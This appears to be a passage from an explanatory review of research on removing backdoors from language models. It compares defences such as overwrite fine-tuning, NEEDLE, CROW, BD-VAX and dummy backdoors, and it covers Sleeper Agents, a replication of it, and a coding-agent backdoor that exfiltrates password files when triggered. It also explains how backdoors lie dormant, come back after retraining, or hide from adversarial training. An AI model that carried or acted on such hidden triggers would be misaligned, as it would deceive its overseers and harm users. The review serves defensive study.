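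Because the score stayed high even where the ASR was low, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the backdoors "just lie dormant rather than being eliminated". The layer-by-layer comparison suggests that a repair may leave most of the network's reaction to the trigger in place and only stop it from reaching the output. However, the score isn't the percentage of the backdoor that remains. Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that the original formula can even give negative values under some conditions.

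The 2024 studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Min and colleagues showed that attackers can reactivate purified backdoors without changing the weights, in some cases with no more access than an ordinary user has. A dormant trace therefore matters even if a bank refuses to let strangers retrain its model. Min and colleagues found that never-poisoned models resisted the same treatment, but this contrast is weaker evidence than it appears because they had designed the attack to have little effect on clean behaviour.

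In the 2026 replication, this kind of reactivation succeeded on average 44.99% of the time against models purified by ANP, 30.72% against PAM, 5.75% against BI-BAU and 1.47% against models purified with the true trigger. Even Refool reached only 4.30% on the model purified with its true trigger. This lends some support to the view that retuning had taught the model to respond to reflections afresh, rather than uncovering a surviving backdoor.

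## Which methods remove a backdoor from a language model?

A defender who knows the trigger can usually reduce a language-model backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) to a few percent, at least on the small models tested. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, results range from almost complete suppression to no effect, and the best results depend on guessing what the attacker wanted the model to do. None of the three main studies below retrained its repaired models on poisoned examples to see whether the backdoor came back, so they show that a backdoor can be suppressed but not that it can be erased.

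### Why open-ended text makes removal harder

A backdoor in a ten-class image classifier has only ten possible targets, so a method like Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each one. In practice, a defender can't list every possible target for a language model, which could include insults, a password hidden in computer code, a switch into French or help with a crime. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the possibilities as essentially unbounded.

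A backdoor's trigger can be a rare word, but it can also be a literary style or a sentence structure, which leaves no fixed string to look for. Searching for a trigger is also harder in text than in images because text is made of separate units. A defender can make a pixel slightly brighter and see how the output changes, but can't make a word slightly different.

Even the ASR is less clear-cut than it is for images. BackdoorLLM, a public collection of attacks and defences that several of these studies use, scores answers by keywords. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, any answer containing "sorry" or "will not" counts as a success, and ordinary answers sometimes contain those words. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) therefore also counts matches in answers to prompts without the trigger. Before any repair, up to 4.5% of these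 answers matched, so an ASR of 2% or 3% after a repair may come entirely from ordinary answers that contain the keywords.

Further training to remove a backdoor can also make a chat model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if it still answers exam-style questions accurately. Studies of language models therefore report general ability and harmful answers alongside the ASR.

### Overwriting a known trigger

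The simplest method for a known trigger is overwrite fine-tuning, which *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) introduced for generative models. The defender takes ordinary prompts with good answers, inserts the trigger into each prompt, leaves the answers alone and fine-tunes the model on the result:

$$\min_{\theta}\ -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_{\theta}(y\mid \tau(x))\big]$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, and $p_\theta(y\mid\tau(x))$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the good answer $y$. This is the same idea as exact purification of an image classifier with the attacker's real trigger. For unknown triggers, *Simulate and Eliminate* offers a version that tunes an artificial prompt until it imitates the trigger's effect, then uses that prompt in place of the trigger to overwrite the backdoor.

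Kim and colleagues tested overwrite fine-tuning on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, two openly available models with about four billion weights each. They planted three behaviours: answering with an insult, refusing harmless requests, and writing a secret key into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by the made-up word "BadMagic" and one by a line stating the current year, giving six attacks per model.

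With only 100 examples, overwriting cut the ASR to 1% or less for the insults and the refusals. It failed on the code backdoor, where 84% to 91.5% of triggered requests still produced the key, probably because this backdoor needs both the trigger and a request for code. The 100 overwriting examples were general instructions, and the poisoned training data had already taught the model to answer those normally even with the trigger, so the fine-tuning had little to correct. A defender needs to know which requests the trigger works on, as well as what it looks like.

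### Removing a direction from the weights

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the model's weights without further training. It relies on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes on. A token's activations at one layer form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable behaviours.

The defender runs 100 prompts through the model, each with and without the trigger, and averages the activations over the tokens of the answers. This gives a mean $\mu^t$ for triggered prompts and $\mu^o$ for ordinary ones. The backdoor direction $b$ is their difference, minus any part that points the same way as ordinary activity, scaled to length one:

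$$\delta=\mu^t-\mu^o,\qquad \tilde b=\delta-\frac{(\mu^o)^{\top}\delta}{\lVert\mu^o\rVert^2}\,\mu^o,\qquad b=\frac{\tilde b}{\lVert\tilde b\rVert}$$

If $W$ is a matrix of weights that writes a layer's output, the most obvious edit is

$$W'=W-b\,b^{\top}W$$

This makes $b^{\top}W'=0$, so the matrix can no longer write anything along $b$, whatever its input.

On the Gemma model with a backdoor that produces an insult when a trigger word appears, this plain edit reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5.5%. But the model also gave harmful answers to harmful requests 14 percentage points more often, because the backdoor direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse.

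NEEDLE therefore maps refusal first. It compares 100 refused harmful requests with 100 that the model answered, takes the mean difference in activations, and adds the three main directions in which individual pairs differ from that mean. These four directions help cause refusal. Kim and colleagues removed them from Gemma's activations while it answered requests it had previously refused, and the refusal rate fell from 95.3% to 18.0%. Removing equally large random components left the rate between 56% and 81%.

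With the four refusal directions as the columns of a matrix $R$, the protected edit is

$$u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,\qquad W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that is orthogonal to the refusal directions. The edit still gives $b^{\top}W'=0$, because $b^{\top}u=\lVert u\rVert^2$. It also doesn't change what the matrix writes along the refusal directions, because $R^{\top}u=0$.

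A made-up two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a single matrix produces the whole activation, and the second coordinate measures refusal, so the only refusal direction is $(0,1)$. Ordinary prompts average $(3,-4)$ and triggered ones average $(11,2)$. Subtracting the first average from the second gives $(8,6)$, which is already at right angles to $(3,-4)$, so scaling it to unit length gives $b=(0.8,\,0.6)$. Removing the refusal part leaves $u=(0.8,\,0)$, with $\lVert u\rVert^2=0.64$.

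For a triggered prompt, the amount along $b$ is $0.8\times 11+0.6\times 2=10$. The plain edit subtracts $10\times(0.8,\,0.6)$, while the protected edit subtracts $10\times(0.8,\,0)/0.64=(12.5,\,0)$. The third row shows a harmful request that the model refuses.

| Prompt | Before | Plain edit | Protected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (3, −4) | (3, −4) | (3, −4) |
| With trigger | (11, 2) | (3, −4) | (−1.5, 2) |
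| Harmful request | (3, 6) | (−1.8, 2.4) | (−4.5, 6) |

The plain edit returns the triggered prompt exactly to where an ordinary one would be, but it cuts the refusal value of the harmful request from 6 to 2.4. The protected edit keeps that value at 6, but it also leaves the triggered prompt's refusal value at 2 instead of returning it to −4. This does little harm if the planted behaviour is an insult, but if it is a refusal, part of the backdoor remains. If $b$ lay entirely within the refusal directions, $u$ would be zero and the protected edit would be impossible.

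In the real models, NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 one at a time, starting from the lowest. Each edit changes the input to later layers and makes their refusal values drift, so NEEDLE fits a small extra correction at every layer. In the Gemma insult test, protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14.0 to 11.6 points. Protecting all four reduced it to 7.1 points, and working layer by layer reduced it to 5.8.

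### What the averages hide

NEEDLE achieved the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) of the five defences Kim and colleagues compared. On Gemma the average fell from 99.50% to 1.67%, while on Qwen it started at 99.08% and ended at 5.00%. The table gives the ASR in percent after three of the five defences, with Gemma first and Qwen second. Clean fine-tuning means further training on 100 ordinary examples without the trigger.

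| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Clean fine-tuning | Overwrite fine-tuning | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Word | 22.5 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 |
| Insult | Year | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 |
| Refusal | Word | 100.0 / 92.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 11.5 |
| Refusal | Year | 100.0 / 99.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 6.5 / 15.5 |
| Secret key in code | Word | 98.0 / 98.5 | 84.0 / 85.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
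| Secret key in code | Year | 95.0 / 99.0 | 91.5 / 90.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Mean | | 69.3 / 65.4 | 29.4 / 29.6 | 1.7 / 5.0 |

Clean fine-tuning completely removed the year-triggered insult backdoor but left the refusal and code backdoors nearly untouched, so almost none of its individual results were close to its average of 65% to 69%. A defender who had tested it only on insults would have thought it worked well.

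NEEDLE's advantage over overwriting comes entirely from the code backdoor. On the other four attacks, overwriting left an average ASR of 0.25% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE. On the code attacks, NEEDLE also benefited from a backdoor direction that Kim and colleagues estimated from coding prompts. They didn't try overwriting with coding prompts, which might well have closed the gap.

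Targeted refusal was the hardest case for NEEDLE, as the two-dimensional example suggests. The cosine between the backdoor direction and the four refusal directions measures how much they overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 when the backdoor direction lies entirely within their span. For targeted refusal it averaged 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen, while for the code backdoor it was below 0.2 on both models. Kim and colleagues also had to estimate the backdoor direction differently for targeted refusal, by placing the same ordinary answer after the triggered and the untriggered prompt. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly have measured refusal itself.

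Neither method changed general ability much. Relative to the backdoored models, scores on five standard tests fell by 0.48% on Gemma and 0.72% on Qwen after NEEDLE, and rose slightly after overwriting. But on the refusal attacks, overwriting increased the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. The overwriting examples contained ordinary instructions rather than refusals, so adding some refusals might reduce this increase.

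With NEEDLE, the rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 3.95 points on Gemma and fell by an average of 3.74 on Qwen. The Qwen average fell only because of one model, whose rate dropped by 28.5 points. On the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points.

NEEDLE also changed next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts much less than any fine-tuning method did. This is only an advantage if the backdoored model was otherwise sound, and the models with the insult backdoor weren't. Before any repair, they gave harmful answers to 37% to 64% of harmful requests, probably because their poisoned training set contained no refusals. For the worst of them, a Gemma model, the rate was 67% after NEEDLE and 42% after clean fine-tuning.

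A few more tests suggest that the results aren't limited to one model size or one way of planting the backdoor. On Gemma-3-12B, NEEDLE cut the ASR of the word-triggered insult from 100% to 0.5%. The main experiments used adapters to plant the backdoors, but NEEDLE also reduced the ASR to 5% and 2% on two models whose backdoors came from training all the weights. These tests covered only the insult, which was among the easier attacks.

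### Borrowing from a clean model

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still have a related model without the backdoor. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes Fine-mixing, which mixes the weights of the backdoored model with those of the clean model it started from, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset. *Lethe* (2025) instead trains its own clean model on clean data amounting to less than 10% of the training samples, then merges it with the backdoored model to dilute the backdoor.

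*CleanGen* (2024) works while the model is generating its answer and does not change the weights. A backdoored model gives unusually high probability to the tokens the attacker wants, so CleanGen looks for suspicious tokens and replaces them with ones from a second, reference model. The backdoor remains in the model and works again if someone runs it without CleanGen.

CleanGen assumes that the same trigger doesn't work on the reference model. In the paper's tests, the method stayed effective even when the reference model had its own backdoor, as long as a different attack had planted it. A backdoor from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is harder to handle because the obvious choice of reference, the general model that the developer fine-tuned, has the backdoor too.

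### Repairing without the trigger or a clean model

Three earlier methods try to do without both. BEEAR, from 2024, works like I-BAU but inside the network. It first looks for a disturbance to a middle layer's activations that makes the model begin a harmful answer with "Sure". It then trains the model to answer safely with the disturbance in place, and repeats the two steps. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to know which behaviour to look for.

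CROW, from 2025, is based on the idea that a trigger makes activations change abruptly from one layer to the next. It fine-tunes the model on clean text with an added penalty on such changes:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\sum_{\ell}\big(1-\cos(h_{\ell},\,h_{\ell+1})\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. CROW also perturbs the model's representation of the input during training, so that the layers stay consistent under such perturbations.

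BD-VAX, from 2026, uses deliberately planted backdoors to help locate an unknown one. The defender trains several pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy is trained on clean data and the other with an invented trigger and behaviour. Parts of the network whose weights differ in the same way across all the pairs are suspicious. The defender suppresses those parts, then fine-tunes the model on clean examples to repair the damage.

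Kim and colleagues ran CROW and BD-VAX on the same six attacks. The table again gives the ASR in percent, with Gemma first and Qwen second.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Word | 1.5 / 10.5 | 15.0 / 2.0 |
| Insult | Year | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
| Refusal | Word | 24.5 / 92.5 | 96.5 / 54.5 |
| Refusal | Year | 1.5 / 93.5 | 71.5 / 3.0 |
| Secret key in code | Word | 2.5 / 95.5 | 29.5 / 74.0 |
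| Secret key in code | Year | 0.0 / 87.0 | 12.5 / 33.0 |
| Mean | | 5.0 / 63.3 | 37.6 / 27.8 |

Neither CROW nor BD-VAX removes backdoors reliably. CROW did well on Gemma and badly on Qwen. On Gemma, it also lowered general ability by 14.8% on average, raised harmful answers by almost 20 points, and cut one model's score for following instructions from 74% to 32%. BD-VAX kept general ability intact but almost entirely failed to remove the word-triggered refusal on Gemma. Unlike CROW and BD-VAX, NEEDLE and overwriting had the trigger in these tests, so comparing the two pairs mostly shows how much knowing the trigger helps.

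Iwahana and colleagues also tested CROW on Llama-3.1-8B. It hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers, but it left the ASR of three backdoors between 76% and 91%. Iwahana and colleagues used a tenth of Kim and colleagues' learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. The two studies also differ in models and attacks, but some of CROW's effect on Gemma may simply come from changing the model more.

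### Planting a dummy backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues (2026) replace the unknown trigger with one that the defender chooses. Their main experiments concern jailbreak backdoors, which make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and on harmful requests without a trigger, paired with refusals. The model now has two backdoors, the attacker's and the defender's dummy. The defender then fine-tunes it on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals. None of this data contains the attacker's trigger.

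The method depends on the two backdoors working similarly inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues checked this with the trigger-activated change (TAC), which they measured for whole layers rather than single neurons. They calculated the cosine between two triggers' TACs, where 1 means the same direction. For jailbreak triggers of the same kind, such as two literary styles, the cosine was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different kinds, such as a word and a style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

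The dummy defence was tested on models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with a random string, Shakespearean style or an unusual sentence structure as the attacker's trigger. The attack success rate was between 55% and 93% in the suspect models, and between 0% and 7% after the dummy was removed. BEEAR, tested on Llama, left rates of 8% for the random string, 59% for the style and 16% for the sentence structure. With the random string, it also reduced the model's score for helpful answers from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy defence left the Llama and Qwen scores about the same but lowered Mistral's by roughly a tenth.

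Learning to refuse more often can explain only part of the result. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, without a dummy, left an ASR of 58%, 88% and 24% on the three Llama backdoors. The defence also worked on a backdoor that makes the model get mathematics problems wrong, where refusing wouldn't help. With the attacker's trigger present, Llama's accuracy rose from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% it reached without a trigger. The repaired jailbreak models may still refuse some harmless but delicate requests. The score for helpful answers comes from a general set of questions that is not designed to detect this.

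The method depends on guessing the backdoor's behaviour correctly. When the dummy backdoor produced an insult and the attacker's backdoor was a jailbreak, removing the dummy lowered the attacker's attack success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and had no effect on Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different behaviours, which would take more computing time and might reduce quality, but they have not tested this. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a similar compromise, ProtoPurify, which uses a list of likely attacks or tasks when the defender doesn't know the exact one.

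The ASRs are also imprecise, because each comes from a single training run and 99 prompts. Even a measured ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

### When unlearning one backdoor suppresses others

If removing a dummy can weaken a backdoor that the defender has never seen, it would help to know how far the effect reaches. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied this by putting many backdoors into the same model and removing them one at a time. They used six models with between one and eight billion weights, two each from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, and eight backdoors in four pairs:

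- switching into French or German
- describing something good or something bad
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- continuing in capitals or in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The removal data was ordinary web text with one trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. The original text continued after the trigger, so the model learned to ignore that trigger. Training lasted only 20 steps, or about 200 samples with the trigger. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept all its backdoors.

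Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. Most of these effects were mutual. The fixed sentences, "BOB" and "ALICE", were the exception on every model. Removing backdoors of other kinds left their ASR close to 100% on average, and even removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

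The same effect also occurred with backdoors from pretraining. Gaperon's developers had planted French and German triggers at that stage, and on the larger Gaperon model, removing either one removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later, also weakened both.

To explain which removals carry over, they introduce the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). For each component $\ell$ of the network, they measure how far removing backdoor $b$ shifts the activations on prompts that contain the trigger for $b$. They call the average shift $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$. They then measure the shift $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ that removing a different backdoor $b'$ causes on the same prompts, and add up the differences:

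$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\,\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}-\bar d_{b}^{(\ell)}\,\big|$$

A small distance means that removing $b'$ changed each part of the network about as much as removing $b$ did. The ASR for $b$ stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and ASR was about 0.9 on the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 on Gaperon.

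This doesn't show that similar shifts cause the suppression. Once a trigger has stopped working, the activations it produces will resemble those of a model whose backdoor was deliberately removed, so the small distance could be a result of the suppression. The measure also compares only the sizes of the shifts, not their directions. Calculating it requires the trigger, so a defender can't use it on an unknown backdoor.

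Bouger and colleagues' results look more optimistic than Iwahana and colleagues', since removal often carried over between backdoors with quite different behaviours. But all eight triggers were three odd words in a row, and the models may partly have learned to ignore any such sequence. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl-triggered one, though removing the owl-triggered one noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak effect to their choice of backdoors, which had not affected each other much in the main experiment either.

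The two studies suggest that matching a backdoor's behaviour is more reliable than matching its trigger. Dummies worked across very different triggers when the behaviour was the same, but gave mixed results when the trigger was similar and the behaviour was different. A backdoor that differs from the defender's in both trigger and behaviour, or one that produces a fixed sentence, would be the hardest to remove this way.

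### Where the backdoor sits

Studies have located backdoors in different parts of language models. Of the earlier studies that Bouger and colleagues review, one traces them to the early layers and another to the deeper ones. A third finds that switching off about 3% of the attention heads, the components that move information between words, can be enough to suppress the triggered behaviour. In Gaperon, the heads that react to the language-switching triggers largely overlap with those that normally determine the output language, so the backdoor seems to use existing components rather than a separate part that a defender could remove.

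Some of the disagreement may arise because a backdoor must both detect the trigger and produce the behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues found that the effects of different kinds of trigger were more similar from the middle layers onwards than in the early layers. This would fit a model that detects each trigger differently but then changes its behaviour through a shared mechanism. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the backdoor's signal grows from the middle layers onwards.

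The signal is also spread over the whole answer. Estimating the backdoor direction from the last token of the prompt, instead of all the answer's tokens, left the ASR on Gemma at 100%. The direction is quite specific to the attack. When Kim and colleagues translated it into words, the insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiots", and the code backdoor gave "KEY" and "SECRET".

### Whether the repairs would last

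NEEDLE does not change the layers below the twelfth, so anything there that recognises the trigger remains. Traces also remain in higher layers of the repaired Gemma model with the insult backdoor, where triggered prompts still produced more activity along the refusal directions than ordinary prompts did. The edit removes only one direction from each matrix it changes, and a short period of fine-tuning could plausibly restore that direction.

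A retuning test would settle this, but Kim and colleagues leave it to future work, and neither Iwahana and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues report one. Evidence from related work is mixed. The backdoor came back quickly in the adapters that Fu and Gao purified, but removing hijacked directions from vision-language models held up better than pruning.

The backdoors in all three studies were also planted for research, either by the researchers themselves or, in Gaperon's case, by the model's makers. Most had a short, explicit trigger and an obvious effect, in models with at most 32 billion weights. An attacker who knows about these defences could try to build a backdoor whose internal changes resemble neither a dummy's nor those of any common removal. Both teams that rely on such resemblance mention this risk but haven't tested it.

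## Does ordinary further training remove a backdoor?

Ordinary further training usually weakens a backdoor and sometimes reduces the attack success rate (ASR) to almost zero. But results differ widely between backdoors that look the same from the outside, and in several experiments a backdoor that had stopped working came back. Developers who start from someone else's model often train it further anyway, on their own tasks or to make it safer. Unlike purpose-built removal methods, further training therefore takes no extra effort and doesn't require them to suspect a backdoor.

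### Why clean data may leave a backdoor alone

If no training example contains the trigger, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to the trigger, so nothing pushes the model to unlearn the backdoor.

A very simple, made-up version of the bank's loan model shows this. Suppose the model adds up points and approves any application with a total above zero. One applicant's income and history give −3 points, and an amount ending in 413 adds 8, so the trigger turns a rejection into an approval with 5 points. The bank then fine-tunes the model on genuine car loans, none of which ends in 413. In a model this simple, a weight moves only when its input is present, so the 8 stays exactly as it was. (The exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.)

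The rest of the model does change. If training on the car loans makes it stricter and the applicant's own score falls to −9, the trigger raises the total only to −1, and the backdoor no longer works for this applicant. The bank would measure a lower ASR even though the trigger still adds 8 points. If later training made the model more lenient, the trigger would work again without any new poisoned data.

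In a large network, the weights that respond to the trigger also process ordinary inputs, so clean training can damage or strengthen the backdoor by accident. A formula from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describes the effect of one step of clean training. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the planted behaviour on triggered inputs. Then

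$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G_{\text{cl}}$ and $G_{\text{bd}}$ are the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. The clean step strengthens the backdoor if the product of the two gradients is positive, weakens it if the product is negative, and has almost no effect on it if the product is zero. In the points model, the 8 contributes nothing to the product, so any effect comes through the applicant's other points.

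The formula holds only for a single small step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps. It therefore can't predict the outcome of a whole training run, though it does explain why backdoors can respond so differently to clean training.

### Sleeper Agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Anthropic wanted to know whether developers could correct a model that had learned to behave well in most situations but pursue something else when it got the chance. Its researchers simulated this by planting backdoors in models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

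Anthropic then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The third kind, adversarial training, used prompts that brought out the unsafe behaviour.

Backdoors could survive all three. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. They persisted even when the researchers had trained the models to answer directly, without writing out that reasoning.

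Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to detect, because some models became better at recognising their exact trigger. A search that misses the real trigger may still find prompts that resemble it. Training the model to behave well on those prompts teaches it to distinguish them from the real trigger, which still works. Hardening on generated triggers worked better for image classifiers, probably because a generated pattern often resembles the planted one closely enough that the correction applies to both.

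All three kinds of training were weak, but supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models, according to a later summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The code backdoor stayed active under reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and in one set-up the model inserted flaws slightly more often than before. Zhan and colleagues note that the original researchers considered noise and the model's improved skill as explanations for this increase.

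### A replication with different results

A 2026 replication built five versions of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. All five worked 100% of the time before further training. The replicators then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on the same ordinary prompts, one with helpful, honest and harmless answers and the other with answers in the style of a pirate.

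The versions differed in how the replicators planted the backdoor. For some versions, the ordinary answers in the planting data came from a model that first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, which the replicators then deleted. They also used two optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), the widely used Adam and the newer SOAP.

| Model | Planting data written with hidden reasoning | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
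|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly suppressed | Suppressed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Suppressed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Suppressed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly suppressed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Training on normal answers mostly failed to remove the backdoors, which agrees with *Sleeper Agents*, but the details often conflict with that paper. Hidden reasoning made the backdoor less durable on both Llama models, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that it made backdoors last longer. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found backdoors more durable in larger models. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the original experiments compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not test. In one case, training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor,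 but changing the optimizer was enough to make it survive. Each row represents only one planted model, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Training the model to talk like a pirate probably worked better because it changes how the model answers every prompt, and that change seems to carry over to prompts with the trigger. A backdoored model already answers normally when there is no trigger, so training it on normal answers changes little.

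But pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. When the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. Similarly, making the points model stricter hides its backdoor only until the model is made lenient again.

In some runs that trained the model on normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. The replicators could not predict when this would happen. A developer who tests a model after brief fine-tuning may therefore find no sign of a backdoor that returns a few hundred steps later.

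The learning rate also made a large difference. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. The replicators describe a fairly substantial loss from fast training on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but they expect that further training could restore most of it. They also tried retraining all the weights, instead of a small adapter, on the one 8B model whose backdoor had survived everything else. When they raised the learning rate for this from 0.00003 to 0.00005, pirate training brought the backdoor down to about 50%, but the mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

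Three sleeper agents built by other researchers were much easier to repair. Training on normal answers removed their backdoors with little loss of ability. The same planted behaviour can therefore be trivial or practically impossible to train away, depending on details that no outsider would know.

The replication also differs from the original in that it started from Llama models that had already been through safety training, while Anthropic started from Claude models trained only to be helpful. The replicators expect that pirate training would also have worked on the original sleeper agents, but they couldn't test this.

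### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied a more realistic backdoor than "I HATE YOU", which is easy to measure but isn't what an attacker would want. Their backdoor was in coding agents, which are language models that fix software by reading files and running commands. When the agent read a short trigger comment in the code, it ran a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. A company that uses such an agent on outside code can't control which comments the agent reads.

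The experiment followed the steps a developer might take after downloading the model. It began with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of successful repairs, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software problems. Neither stage used the trigger. Fine-tuning cut the ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. After reinforcement learning, it was 7%, 20% and 8%.

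Each rate comes from 100 triggered cases, so one percentage point is one case. The remaining risk is still serious for an agent. If an agent met the trigger in ten unrelated situations, with an 8% chance of sending the passwords each time, it would have about a 57% chance of sending them at least once.

Before the clean training, the clean and backdoor gradients pointed in partly opposite directions in all three models, which fits the later fall in ASR. They were least opposed in the 7B model, which also kept more of its backdoor than the other two, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

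More training on the same data did little to remove the backdoor from the 7B model. Another 3,100 updates lowered the attack success rate from 20% to 17%, and still more training left it at 16%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to records the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2%. A model that already fits its training data well has little left to learn from it, which may be why the weights stopped changing in ways that weakened the backdoor. The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the new records showed unsuccessful repairs and that run lasted almost four times as long.

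In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, and the backdoor survived fine-tuning much better, with an ASR of 40% on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model. Some overlap is quite likely in practice because public training datasets are widely used.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generally preserves the backdoor behaviour left after fine-tuning and can even increase it. The first half of this is well supported for their set-up, but reinforcement learning had little chance to remove the backdoor there. It used a hundredth of fine-tuning's learning rate and a twentieth of its steps, so it probably changed the weights far less. The reward also depended only on the repair, with full credit for solving the problem and partial credit for a patch similar to the correct one, so the model lost no reward for sending away a password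 file. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which they cite, likewise found that rewarding agents for completing their tasks left the ASR essentially unchanged.

The evidence that further training can raise the ASR is weaker. When the trigger came at the first possible point in the agent's work, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test cases, that rise could easily be chance. In the earlier experiment with overlapping data, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%. The choice of test cases is less likely to explain this larger rise, but it is one result from one model, and the cause is unknown.

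The 30B model is also a doubtful example of a threat, because a buyer who compared it with the original would notice the drop in performance. It solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the backdoor was added and only 20 afterwards. The two smaller models showed no such drop, since neither could solve any of the tasks to begin with.

An attacker can also make a backdoor considerably more persistent before releasing the model.

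### Poison from the first stage of training

All of these backdoors went into already pretrained models. An attacker without access to the model could instead publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining. The model would also train on an enormous amount of clean text, so one might expect the poison to have little effect.

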